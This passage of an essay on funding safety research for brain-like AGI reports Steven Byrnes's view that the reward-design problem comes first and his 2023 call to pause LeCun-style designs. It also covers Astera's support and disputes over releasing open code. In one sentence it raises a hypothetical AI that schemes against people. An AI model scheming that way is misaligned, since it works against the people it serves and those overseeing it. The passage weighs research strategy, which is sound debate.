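Byrnes doubts that his own work needs an early version. He says a somewhat less than human AI that schemed against people wouldn't help him, because he is held back by not knowing what reward to write, and researchers already have enough information to start on that. In 2023 he argued that work on a design like LeCun's should stop until somebody had solved the reward problem. A funder who finds that too strict could still pay for work on the reward problem first, since progress on it does little to make agents more capable. Astera has supported both kinds of work. Foresight Institute's *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI* introduces Byrnes as a research fellow at Astera.

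Funders also disagree about what to release. The Thousand Brains Project wants its open software to be widely adopted, which is harmless while the software is limited to tasks such as recognising mugs. LeCun thinks restricting open models on safety grounds is "medieval", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Astera says it will consider the safety implications before it publishes code or results. That is sensible, but outside researchers can't check the safety of code they haven't seen, and most of the people qualified to check it are working on language models.
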